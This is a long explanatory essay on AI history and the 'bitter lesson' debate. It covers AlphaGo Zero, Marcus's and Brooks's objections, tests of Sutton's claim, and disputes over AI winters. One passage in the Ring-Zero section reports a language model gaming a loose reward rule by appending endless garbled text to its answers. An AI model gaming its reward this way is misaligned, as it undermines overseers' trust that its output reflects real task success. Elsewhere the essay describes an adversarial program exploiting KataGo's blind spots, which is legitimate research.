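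One of AlphaGo's neural networks first learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions in their online games, then improved by playing against itself. In October 2017 DeepMind published a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games in training. The table shows the other changes.

| | AlphaGo in 2016 | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | Used to train the first network | None |
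| Description of the board | The stones, and features that people chose, such as how close a group is to capture | The stones now and at the last few moves, and whose turn it is |
| Networks | One to propose moves and one to predict the winner | One that does both |
| How it judges a position | The network's prediction, averaged with the result of a rapid simulated game | The network's prediction |

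AlphaGo Zero starts with random settings and improves by repeating a loop.

1. The network looks at a position and gives each move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A procedure called *Monte Carlo tree search* explores 1,600 continuations. It spends most of its effort on moves that the network favours or that have turned out well so far, and ends with a better set of preferences than the network's own.
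3. The program plays a move according to those preferences, and carries on in the same way until the game is over.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.

The improved network makes the next search better, and the better search gives the network something better to imitate.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. That match is weak evidence about the effect of training on human games, because the two programs differed in many other ways. DeepMind made a closer comparison by training a network of the same design on human games alone. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, and at first it was also the stronger player, but the self-taught network overtook it within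 24 hours. Imitating people seems to have limited the human-trained network to roughly their level of play.

This still leaves open whether human games would help as a starting point for self-play. The best test is AlphaGo Master, which used the new network and search but also human games and hand-chosen features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat it 89 to 11. Human games were clearly unnecessary, but it is less clear that they did harm, because the two programs may not have had the same amount of training.

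The final version had a rating of 5,185, which *Truth From Zero* (2017) puts more than 1,500 points above the best human players. The ratings come mainly from games among programs, so the exact gap is an extrapolation, but nobody doubts that the program would win. Someone who played five games a day for 50 years would finish about 91,000, and the three-day version of the program had already played more than fifty times that many.

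### Marcus's objection

DeepMind said that AlphaGo Zero had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disagreed in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He argued that what a system can do depends on its built-in algorithms, its built-in ways of representing a problem, its built-in knowledge, and its experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. AlphaGo Zero began with the rules of Go, the layout of the board, tree search, a way of exploiting the board's symmetries, and *convolution*, which applies the same pattern detector at every point so the network doesn't have to relearn a pattern for each part of the board. Experts on computer Go had chosen all of these.

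Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick actions. He thought it plausible that the Atari program could not have mastered Go, and concluded that part of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from what its designers had built in. He also suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari program on Go and kept quiet about a failure, but his only reason was that it would have been easy to try.

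The objection covers several components, which other results allow us to check separately. Tree search was essential. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero's network, choosing moves without any search, had a rating of 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the complete program. Search had also produced the move preferences that the network was trained on, so it contributed even to the lower rating.

The next program, AlphaZero, did not use the symmetries even in Go, and it was slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. MuZero later matched AlphaZero at Go with less knowledge of the rules. It learned what its moves would lead to, though it still needed to be told which moves were legal in the actual game and who had won.

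Marcus said he would be astonished if a version without convolution, or something equivalent, learned as well in a similar time. The best evidence comes from chess, where Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's, has replaced its convolutional networks with transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Its developers report that it now plays better, even though a transformer, unlike a convolutional network, does not have to treat different parts of the board alike. This only partly answers Marcus, because the new networks could learn from an enormous stock of games played by the old ones, and because moving a pattern across the board changes its significance less in Go than in chess.

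Marcus was right that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate and that it would have been far weaker without its search. But the components that proved hardest to remove are the least specific to Go. Tree search works for many games, and convolution came from image recognition. The components specific to Go, such as the human games, the hand-chosen features and the symmetries, could all be removed. His argument therefore counts more against the phrase "tabula rasa" than against the claim that a program can do without human expertise in the game it plays.

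### What the winners could do elsewhere

In all three fields, researchers replaced much of the hand-written knowledge in their programs with computation, in the form of search or learning. The conditions were unusually favourable. Chess and Go have fixed rules, a program can easily play itself millions of times, and every game ends with an undisputed result. Speech has no simulator, but there were plenty of recordings, and anyone can check a transcript against what the speaker said. By contrast, someone trying to get a bill through parliament may have only one attempt, and people may not agree afterwards on whether the amended bill was a success. Contests have not tested whether computation can replace experience in work like that.

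A program can win without a sound grasp even of the game it plays. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much like AlphaGo Zero. The attacking program learned to make KataGo misjudge large ring-shaped groups of stones, and won over 97% of their games at settings where KataGo would normally defeat any human. It plays ordinary Go so poorly that amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help. KataGo, which had learned from its own games, failed on a type of position that those games seldom contained, much as expert systems had failed on cases outside their rules.

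A system that wins at its own task may be unable to do anything else. Deep Blue couldn't play checkers, and Harpy could recognize only the sentences in its network. Marcus pointed out that a person who knows Go can play on a board of another size, say whether a position is symmetrical, or try to lose on purpose, and that AlphaGo Zero could do none of these without retraining.

The methods transferred to new problems much better than the programs did. In 1950 Shannon hoped that chess would act as a "wedge" into other problems, and he listed translation among them. In the late 1980s the IBM group applied its speech recognition formula to translation between French and English, using the records of the Canadian parliament for examples. It worked well enough to change the field, but the group had to train a new system because nothing its speech recognizer, Tangora, had learned about the sound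 of English helped with French.

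## The bitter lesson and the attempts to test it

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. His 2019 essay draws one lesson from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, but it is barely two pages long and contains no measurements. Other researchers have since argued about what the lesson implies, and a few have tried to test it.

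### Sutton's argument

Sutton reasons roughly as follows.

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper. Over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, researchers gain access to vastly more of it.
2. Search and learning can make use of any amount of extra computation.
3. Building in what people know about a domain always helps at first, but the gains level off.
4. The built-in knowledge then gets in the way. It complicates a program so that extra computation helps less, and researchers who have spent years on it are reluctant to give it up.
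5. In the long run, therefore, general methods that exploit computation win.

Sutton gives a second reason not to build in knowledge. A mind's knowledge of space, objects and other agents is endlessly complex, so nobody can finish writing it down. Cyc's history fits this argument fairly well. He wants researchers to build in only the procedures for discovering such knowledge.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, the claim that using knowledge and using computation tend to conflict in practice. Sutton concedes that they need not. If they did not, a researcher could build in the knowledge and add the computation too. The evidence from games is mixed. Stockfish improved when a learned network replaced its hand-written evaluation function, but the human games in AlphaGo Master's training did no clear harm.

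### How long is the long run?

An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a knowledge-based chess program starts 300 rating points ahead of a general one. Each time the available computation doubles, the knowledge-based program gains 50 points and the general program gains 80.

| Doublings | Computation, compared with the start | Knowledge-based program | General program |
|---|---|---|---|
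| 0 | 1 | 300 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 550 | 400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 800 | 800 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1,050 | 1,200 |

The gap shrinks by 30 points per doubling, so the programs are level after 300 ÷ 30 = 10 doublings.

How many years that takes depends on how fast computation grows. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) estimated that the computation used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that. At the older rate the general program catches up in nearly 17 years, and at the newer one in five. Five years fits Sutton's description of a wait only slightly longer than a typical research project, but 17 years is most of a career. Sutton's argument relies on falling prices, whereas the faster growth came partly from companies spending more on each system, and spending can't grow that fast indefinitely.

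The task's deadline matters as well. Someone who needs the best program in three years should choose the knowledge-based one even if computation doubles every six months, because after six doublings it still leads by 600 to 480. If a rating of 500 is enough, the knowledge-based program reaches it after four doublings and the general one after a little more than six. An engineer can therefore agree with Sutton about the long run and still be right to write rules for a particular task.

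Small changes in the rates of improvement greatly change how many doublings the general program needs to catch up. If it gains 60 points per doubling instead of 80, it needs 30 doublings, or about a billion times the original computation. If it gains 80 but the knowledge-based program stops improving at 500 points, as Sutton's third step suggests it might, the general program catches up after six or seven. A third program with the 300-point head start that also gained 80 points per doubling would never lose its lead. The example therefore supports leaving knowledge out only if the knowledge lowers the gain from each doubling, which is Sutton's fourth step.

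### Human design in the general methods

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the supposedly general methods rely heavily on human design. Convolution, for example, exists because people know that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also design each network, choose how to train it, and collect and label the examples. He called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without human knowledge when the human work has only moved elsewhere.

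One of Brooks's examples is a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and they recognize red under different kinds of light, an ability called colour constancy. Brooks argued that labelling enough images to teach a network colour constancy builds in knowledge just as much as programming it directly does.

Sutton's essay already includes convolution among the few assumptions that modern vision networks keep, and a later result suggests that Brooks overestimated how much the networks need it. In 2020 researchers at Google trained transformers on images, cutting each picture into small squares and leaving the network to learn almost everything else about how the squares relate. The transformers did slightly worse than convolutional networks when both learned from about a million images. With hundreds of millions they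 did better, and they took less computation to train than the best convolutional networks. Sutton predicts this sort of crossover, but somebody had to collect those images, and they came with labels, so the result doesn't answer Brooks's point about data.

Brooks and Sutton are partly counting different things. Brooks wants to count all the human ingenuity a system requires, plus the money and electricity it uses. Sutton objects mainly to ingenuity about one domain, which people have to supply again for the next domain. Convolution and the transformer each serve many domains, so they are poor examples of what he warns against. A set of labelled traffic signs is a much better example, because it is useless for diagnosing infections.

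It can be hard to say what counts as built-in knowledge. Vincent Sitzmann, a computer vision researcher, recently described three-dimensional models of a scene as a hand-crafted representation of the kind Sutton warns against. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) replies that objects have three dimensions, so a 3D reconstruction is a measurement, like a CT scan. It adds that image generators learn from billions of pictures, while some generators of 3D objects learn from fewer than a million examples. This comparison is loose because the two kinds of system do different jobs. Using 3D data may work well, but it is compatible with the bitter lesson only if the data counts as measurement rather than human design, and the essay gives no rule for deciding which it is.

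Brooks also objected to the premise that computation would keep getting cheaper. He cited computer architects who thought the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. At that rate, the ten doublings in the example would take two centuries. So far developers have got round the problem by using more chips and more specialized ones. Brooks had predicted the specialization, and he also thought training would become so expensive that only very large companies could afford it, which has been true of the biggest systems.

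### Closed domains and chosen examples

A year later, Marcus (2020) made a different objection in *The Next Decade in AI*. He pointed out that Sutton's examples all come from closed-ended domains, such as games, speech recognition and image classification, whereas common sense is open-ended. As an example of open-ended problem solving, he mentioned the Apollo 13 mission, when engineers faced a problem that nobody can practise a million times. They had to improvise an air filter from what was on board before the astronauts ran out of breathable air.

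Marcus's evidence was the output of GPT-2, a language model then about a year old. In one prompt, he wrote that he had left his clothes with a dry cleaner the day before and had not collected them, then asked where they were. The output was "at my mom's house". In another, six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and the model's output for the total was seventeen. Marcus concluded that such systems would remain unreliable unless they reasoned with structured internal models of the world, and he recommended combining neural networks with explicit knowledge.

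Within a few years, larger language models easily answered questions like these, without anyone adding the explicit knowledge that Marcus recommended. This supports Sutton's view, since more computation and data fixed errors that Marcus had attributed to the models' design. But the support is limited, because a question about dry cleaning has an agreed answer and the models had read an enormous amount of human writing about clothes, shops and errands. The improvised air filter is a better test of Marcus's distinction because it requires a plan that works the first time in conditions nobody has faced before.

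Sutton's examples also show only that general methods can win, not how often they do. He discusses four fields, and general methods won in all of them. He doesn't discuss any field in which people tried search or learning on a large scale and got nowhere, or one in which hand-written rules are still the sensible choice, such as calculating income tax. The phrase "in the long run" also makes the claim hard to disprove, because wherever hand-built knowledge is still ahead, a supporter can answer that general methods haven't overtaken it yet.

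In Sutton's defence, chess, Go, speech and vision were among AI's main test cases, and many of the researchers who worked on them expected methods built on human knowledge to work best. A fair test would still have to fix a list of fields and a date in advance.

### Are language models an example?

Many people regard large language models as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson, because they improved so much as developers used more computation. Sutton is not so sure. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he agreed that language models exploit massive computation but said that they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another example of methods built on human knowledge losing to general methods that use computation.

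His reason is that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. A system that predicts the result of an action and then acts can use the actual result to correct its prediction. Text provides no such correction, and the supply of good text is limited. Patel suggested that a model solving mathematics problems does have a goal, but Sutton thought mathematics was a special case. He said that working out the consequences of known rules is more like planning, whereas learning how the physical world behaves takes experience.

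In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that human data is close to exhausted as a source of progress in mathematics, programming and science, and that the next systems will learn mostly from experience. These agents would learn continuously over a long period instead of in short conversations, and would be free to reason in ways that people don't. They would act on the world and observe the results directly, and their rewards would come from those results instead of a person's opinion of their plans. For example, an agent that helps someone get fit might learn from the person's heart rate and sleep.

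Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a language a computer can check. It started from roughly 100,000 human proofs, then generated about 100 million more by trial and error, learning from the ones that passed the check. This shows how far experience can extend human data, but the program still needed the human proofs to start. It also had a perfect measure of success in the proof checker, whereas heart rate is a much worse measure of fitness. Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, and *Learning from experience* (2026) puts its reported first funding at around a billion dollars, so investors, at least, take the idea seriously.

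In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel came to accept part of Sutton's view. He now read the bitter lesson as advice to find the methods that make the best use of computation, not just to use as much as possible. A language model does badly by that standard because it uses most of its computation to answer users and learns nothing while doing so. But Patel still thought that imitating people was a good way to prepare a system to learn from experience, and AlphaProof's history supports this view.

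Sutton's doubts make it harder to use the bitter lesson to explain why language models are so broad. Silver and Sutton themselves credit these models with "a sweeping level of generality" and attribute it to human data. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from experience, could only play Go. So far, breadth has come from human data, which Sutton expects to become obsolete.

### Twenty years of computer vision papers

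*Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) looked for the lesson in the proceedings of a leading computer vision conference, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). The researchers took a random sample of about 200 papers from each year between 2005 and 2024. Three language models read each title and abstract and scored the paper from 0 to 10 on five questions:

- Does it rely on learning more than on human engineering?
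- Does it rely on search more than on hand-written heuristics?
- Does the method improve with more computation?
- Is the method general?
- Does it rest on fundamental principles of mathematics and computation, as opposed to imitating human thought?

Scores for learning and for improving with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply from 2015 to 2020. This is reasonable evidence that the field changed direction, though people who attended the conference would already have known that.

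The researchers then checked whether high-scoring papers had more citations than others from the same year. Before 2015, the total score never explained more than about 5% of the variation in citations (measured on a logarithmic scale). It explained 17% in 2015, 13% in both 2016 and 2017, and between 0.2% and 9% in later years. In 2017, one extra point out of a possible 50 was associated with about 20% more citations. The scores therefore predicted citations best while neural networks were taking over the field, which may simply mean that researchers cited papers about whatever everyone was adopting.

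The results for the separate questions fit Sutton's argument less well. Generality had no consistent relationship with citations. Search is one of his two favoured methods, yet from 2016 to 2021 papers with higher search scores had fewer citations once the researchers controlled for the other scores. These figures are fragile because the five scores overlap heavily. The researchers also instructed the language models to count gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, as a form of search, which makes the first two questions harder to tell apart.

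No person checked the scores. The three models' scores agreed fairly well on four of the questions, but hardly at all on fundamental principles. The models may have recognized famous papers and scored them with hindsight, since they were trained on text written after most of the papers appeared.

Sutton's claim was about performance, and citations are a poor measure of it. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found only a weak link between citations and reviewers' scores at most of the venues it examined, and almost none at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) treats citations as a measure of influence, not quality, and warns that titles and abstracts often leave out important information about a paper's methods. The counts for 2024 are even weaker evidence, because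 the researchers collected them about a month after that year's conference. A direct test would give old and new methods increasing amounts of computation and record how well each performs.

### A reward that stopped being necessary

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Ring-Zero*. They took two language models that had already learned to predict text, one with 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and one with a trillion, and trained them to solve mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for correct final answers and gave them no human-written worked solutions to imitate.

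After 3,600 training steps, the larger model solved 89% of the problems from a 2024 American competition for high-school students, while the smaller model solved 72% after 5,200 steps. Tang and colleagues also wanted both models to lay out their reasoning clearly and check their own answers. The larger model did this without being rewarded for it, but the smaller one did it only after they added a reward. Tang and colleagues presented this as a confirmation of the bitter lesson.

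The comparison fits part of Sutton's argument, because a piece of human design was useful at one scale and unnecessary at the next. But it involves only two models, and Tang and colleagues illustrate the larger one's habits with selected examples. It also doesn't show that the special reward would have held the larger model back, which Sutton's fourth step would predict.

Much human design also remained in the larger run. Tang and colleagues rewarded both models for putting the reasoning and the answer in marked sections and then stopping. When they tried a looser rule on the smaller model, it learned to add endless garbled text after its answers. They also limited how far the larger model could drift from a recent version of itself in the first stage of training, raised the length limit on its answers in steps, and chose harder problems as it improved. Most of these measures would suit other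 subjects with checkable answers, so they are closer to convolution than to hand-written mathematics.

Human knowledge had also entered through the text the models first learned from. Tang and colleagues state that their kind of training cannot supply a mathematical concept missing from that text. The larger model's reasoning included phrases like "brain fart", which they suspect came from internet forums. The model may have picked up its habit of checking its work from those forums too.

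The smaller model scored 86% on the 2024 competition when it imitated the larger model's solutions, which was better than it did when it learned by trial and error. Supplied knowledge was still the better choice at that scale, as the crossover example would suggest, but here the knowledge came from a machine rather than from people.

### When conditions change

Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that the bitter lesson holds only in stable domains with plenty of data. Chess has had the same rules for centuries, but hospitals change their procedures and economies go into recession. Where conditions shift, he says, a large model learns patterns that soon stop being true, and a simple model built on an expert's choice of factors holds up better. For example, a doctor might exclude time of admission from a program's predictors because its link to patients' outcomes could vanish when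 the hospital changes its shifts.

Lukas tested this on loans and intensive care. He scored each model by the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who defaulted, or died, than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For loans, he trained models on records from 2011 and 2012 and tested them on loans from 2015 and 2016. A transformer's score fell by 0.039 from 0.720, while the score of a simple formula with eight factors chosen by experts rose by 0.020.

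The intensive care results show a problem with the way he counts wins.

| Model | Score on 2008–2014, the training period | Score on 2017–2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network using all available numerical data | 0.954 | 0.760 | −0.194 |
| Simple formula with nine factors | 0.733 | 0.739 | +0.006 |

Lukas names the simple formula the winner because its score is more stable. But the neural network was still slightly better in the later period, and a hospital choosing between them would want to know which one predicts deaths more accurately. Changing conditions may not explain all of the fall in the network's score. Its first score is for the same period it learned from, so it could have done well there by memorizing individual cases. The two models also had different information, so it is difficult to say how much their size mattered.

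Lukas also reviewed 15 domains and reported that his test for unstable conditions picked the better type of model in 13. He calls this exploratory, and he counted wins in the unstable domains by the same standard of stability. His selection rules left out fields such as language modelling, where large models win easily. Sutton chose fields that suit his conclusion, and Lukas's review has much the same weakness.

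The underlying argument is stronger than these results. If the patterns in a field last three years, nobody can collect more than three years of useful data, however cheap computation becomes. In the crossover example, each change in conditions would take away some of the points the general program had gained. Sutton could reply that a system that keeps learning from experience would adapt. Lukas answers that it needs feedback from the new conditions, which often arrives only after the system has failed. Who is right probably depends on how fast the field changes compared with how fast the system can learn. In many attempts to steer events, other people change their behaviour in response.

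Lukas has at least made a testable prediction. He expects that in hospital trials up to 2029, large models will often fail to beat simple risk scores by a clinically significant margin.

### A lesson about building systems

"The Bitter Lesson" advises people who build AI systems to rely on search and learning and to leave out what they know about the domain. A company could follow that advice by training a thousand systems, each excellent at one task and useless at the rest, or by training one system that does all thousand tasks. Theorems about learning limit what any method can do across every conceivable problem, but even if Sutton is right about everything, his essay gives no reason to expect one of these outcomes over the other.

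Sutton hopes for agents that "can discover like we can", which would make the finished system more like the general method that produced it. AlphaGo Zero stopped learning when its training ended, so its competence was fixed from then on. An agent that kept learning in use could become competent in a new field by working in it. The generality of its skill would then depend on how quickly it learned in each new field and how many mistakes it could safely make while learning.

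## Whether the historical record shows a pendulum

Sutton presents AI's history as a series of defeats for built-in knowledge. In 1977, Goldstein and Papert, two researchers at MIT, described a change in knowledge's favor. They wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* that AI had gone through "a shift in paradigm". Researchers, they said, had stopped looking for a few powerful techniques and now asked how to represent large amounts of knowledge so that a program could use it. Together, the two accounts make AI's history look like a pendulum, but both come from people who had taken a side.

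### The announcement of 1977

Goldstein and Papert took the terms *power strategy* and *knowledge strategy* from an earlier paper by Papert and Marvin Minsky. The power strategy is to seek improvements that help with any subject, such as parallel computers, better search or stronger logical deduction. The knowledge strategy is to seek better ways to express and use many particular kinds of knowledge. Goldstein and Papert favoured the knowledge strategy because a decade of trials had shown that programs relying on uniform search or logic were hopelessly inefficient on complex problems that involved a lot of knowledge.

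They argued, as Lenat and Feigenbaum later did, that understanding ordinary sentences takes knowledge of the world. In "John tickled the girl with the feather", most people assume that John used the feather to tickle her. If the sentence mentions a funny nose instead of a feather, even a five-year-old knows that the nose is the girl's and that John did not tickle her with it.

The knowledge that a system relies on can be general. Goldstein and Papert counted general problem-solving schemes as knowledge, along with facts about how to find the mistake in a failed plan. They thought that some facts help only in one area, while others improve a person's abilities in general. Their knowledge strategy is therefore compatible with a general skill at steering outcomes, whereas Lenat and Feigenbaum's knowledge principle leaves much less room for one.

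The change was also older than the announcement suggests. Minsky and Papert's *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971) already had a chapter called "Knowledge and Generality", which began by contrasting uniform procedures with heuristic knowledge. Goldstein and Papert's own history of the field also describes three periods rather than a pendulum. The classical period was one of search and theorem proving. In the romantic period, researchers promoted one approach after another as a complete theory of intelligence. In the modern period, they were working out when each approach was appropriate. Goldstein and Papert admitted that the trend away from traditional methods could go too far.

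Goldstein and Papert expected knowledge to replace much of the search. In 1963 a program by James Slagle solved calculus problems by searching for a suitable combination of basic formulas. Four years later Joel Moses designed SIN, a program that knew enough about integration to need no search. Goldstein and Papert thought language programs would move in the same direction, and within a few years would rarely have to abandon one reading of a sentence and try another.

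### Newell's reply

Newell disagreed in 1982. He wrote that search kept appearing in the knowledge-based programs, and that where it didn't, the problems were extremely easy relative to the knowledge people had put in. SIN may be an example. Both sides could agree that enough knowledge makes some problems easy, but they disagreed about how many.

Newell also pointed out that an intelligent system needs two kinds of search, one through the possibilities in a problem and another through its memory for knowledge to guide the first. A chess program searches through possible positions, and their number grows very quickly as it looks further ahead. A program with 500 rules also has to search its memory for the ones that apply, but its designers can organize the memory to make this fast. Newell therefore concluded that the dispute had broadened the field rather than replaced one paradigm with another.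 He had a stake in this conclusion, since heuristic search was largely his own contribution.

Newell listed about thirty disputes in AI's first quarter-century, with about fifteen active at any one time. He dated the dispute over search and knowledge to 1965–80 and a separate one over power and generality to 1965–75, but warned that all his dates were very approximate. Newell called a program powerful if it did a single difficult task well. Minsky and Papert used "power strategy" to mean the search for uniform methods that work on any subject. A move "away from power" is therefore a move towards general programs in Newell's terms, but away from general methods in Minsky and Papert's.

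Newell's account can be arranged like this:

| Period | Tasks that attracted the most attention | How the programs mainly worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–65 | Single hard tasks, such as chess, proofs and calculus | Heuristic search |
| 1965–75 | Everyday reasoning, studied through small puzzles and simple stories | General theorem provers at first, then procedures with knowledge built in |
| From 1975 | Real professional tasks, such as medical diagnosis | A lot of domain knowledge, with modest search |

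This does not match the usual account, in which AI begins with generality and then gives it up. According to Newell, most programs of the first decade were specialized, and the turn to generality came in the mid-1960s. His own General Problem Solver, from 1957, was an exception, though Ernst's work on its eleven tasks dates from the mid-1960s. Interest in generality and interest in knowledge then grew together, partly because researchers who wanted programs with common sense discovered how much knowledge such programs would need. Expert systems later brought attention back to single hard tasks, but with a different method from the one that had led in the 1950s. The range of tasks and the source of the programs' ability changed separately, so the history does not fit the image of a pendulum, which swings back and forth along a single path.

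Newell's list contains a smaller episode that is closer to a swing. In 1965 the logician Alan Robinson published *resolution*, a single rule of inference that works on statements about any subject. From "the switch is off or the lamp is lit" and "the lamp is not lit or the bulb works", it derives "the switch is off or the bulb works". For a few years it seemed that every general AI system would be built around a theorem prover using this rule. But the theorem provers treated all statements alike and had no way to use advice about which ones mattered, so combinatorial explosion limited them to trivial problems. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere argued for building knowledge into procedures instead, and little work on theorem proving continued. By the end of the 1970s it was reviving, mainly in Europe, in the form of the programming language Prolog.

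Uniform logic rose, fell and partly recovered within about fifteen years. In the usual story, the field as a whole was making a single move from general methods to knowledge during those years.

### The winter that may not have happened

Many popular histories describe two AI "winters", when funding and confidence ran out. They usually date the first from 1974 to 1980 and blame it on the Lighthill report. If that winter happened, it would fit the pendulum account well, because general methods would have failed just before the field turned to domain knowledge.

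The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the first AI winter did not happen. SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew by about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and about 23% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Use of "artificial intelligence" stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period often described as a golden age, and then rose steadily through the 1970s.

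Membership figures measure interest, not results, and they don't show which methods members preferred. The ACM's total membership is also an imperfect comparison, because its special interest groups were becoming more important in general and others may have grown quickly too. Still, it is unlikely that the field was collapsing while its membership nearly tripled.

Haigh acknowledges that some laboratories suffered. In the early 1970s Congress, concerned during the Vietnam War about the military's influence on universities, barred the Defense Department's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. This hurt the few elite laboratories that had relied on the agency's generous contracts. Members of those laboratories later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, which may be why a local shortage of money is remembered as an AI winter for the whole field. Congress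 was not judging search or theorem proving, so the cuts are poor evidence that general methods had failed.

AI teaching expanded throughout the period, as Haigh showed in a later column for Communications of the ACM. The ACM's first model curriculum, in 1968, included AI as one of 22 courses, recommended only for master's students and undergraduates specializing in theory. The ACM called the course "essentially descriptive" and noted that it could be a survey of examples. Haigh found seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977. In 1978 the ACM recommended an elective on the field's basic concepts, and in 1991 it listed AI and robotics among ten subjects that every computer science student should cover, though for only nine hours of lectures.

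### The winter that did

The real slump followed the boom in expert systems and had begun by 1991. Governments in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe had put money into AI from the early 1980s because they feared Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. In 1984 Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, told a conference panel to imagine that the large government projects failed, every start-up closed and researchers renamed their work to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He thought this unlikely, but much of it happened within five years. The Ngram counts for "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" were about equal at their peak in the late 1980s, then both fell sharply. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common as at its peak, and still declining.

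As the expert systems failed, the US defence research agency moved its money to supercomputers for numerical calculation, which belonged to neither side of AI's dispute. A pendulum would have brought back general methods. Some AI work still did well, including speech recognition, which had been part of the same government programme. The slump was also not worldwide. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh warns that most histories in English treat AI as an almost entirely American and British project, but his own counts have the same limitation because they come from an American society and from books in English.

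### Work that continued under other names

Ngram counts measure how often a phrase appears, and many of the people developing general learning methods avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". McCarthy, who coined it in 1955, later wrote that he had wanted to escape association with cybernetics, an older field that studied feedback and control in machines and animals. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk on the term's history as a brand, Haigh argues that whether people called a project AI depended more on who was doing it and who was funding it than on its technical content. His examples include speech recognition and theorem proving.

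Neural networks were the most important work to end up outside AI. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the people who built them went to the same conferences as Newell and Simon. The two groups then drifted apart, and in 1971 the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition, where most neural network research took place. Elaine Rich gave such networks two sentences in her 1983 textbook, dismissing all attempts to make a random network learn as failures. Research on them still revived in the 1980s, mostly under the names "pattern recognition" and "machine learning".

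When neural networks became the dominant method in AI in the 2010s, then, much of the change was in what people called AI. The first move away from hand-written rules was to probability rather than neural networks, as Haigh explains in another Communications of the ACM column, and it took place during the AI winter.

Some work within AI also didn't fit its period. Newell noted that by 1975 the best chess programs examined about a million positions per move. Chess programmers kept increasing search throughout the expert-systems boom, and IBM's statistical speech group completed its dictation system near the height of that boom.

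Research on learning also revived within AI in the late 1970s, and Newell gave much of the credit to if-then rules, the format in which expert systems stored their knowledge. The designer of a learning program must decide what the program can change about itself. If it can rewrite its code in any way, it has too many possibilities to search, and if it can adjust only a few settings, it can't learn much. Adding one rule at a time is a workable compromise, so the format most closely associated with hand-coded knowledge also helped researchers build programs that learned instead.

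*History of Ideas in the Science of AI*, a 2026 book by Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp, describes the history of AI as a web rather than a pendulum, with research threads that emerge, change, combine and sometimes fade. This fits the record better, but it is harder to refute because almost any history could be described as a web. Steels, Dooms and van Trijp also argue for more variety in today's research, which gives them a reason to emphasize variety in the past.

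### General algorithms for well-defined problems

Geffner's account of AI in the 1980s has little to do with the choice between search and knowledge. Programmers had been writing programs for loosely defined problems, such as understanding a story, and the programs failed on cases the programmers had not anticipated. One response was to build expert systems, because in a narrow field people could hope to write down everything relevant. Cyc was another. But researchers increasingly moved to problems with an exact mathematical definition, and to algorithms that could handle every problem fitting the definition. This shift produced learning algorithms and *solvers*, which include the planners that Geffner contrasts with learners.

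Planners take on the same kind of problem as GPS, but GPS needed a person to specify which differences mattered. A modern planner can work out its own guidance by solving an easier version of the problem, in which anything true stays true. Suppose a van has to deliver a parcel from a depot to a shop and then return. The real plan has four steps: load, drive to the shop, unload and drive back. The easier version needs only the first three, because the van still counts as being at the depot after it has driven to the shop. The planner can find such plans quickly even for large problems, and it uses their length to estimate how far each state is from the goal.

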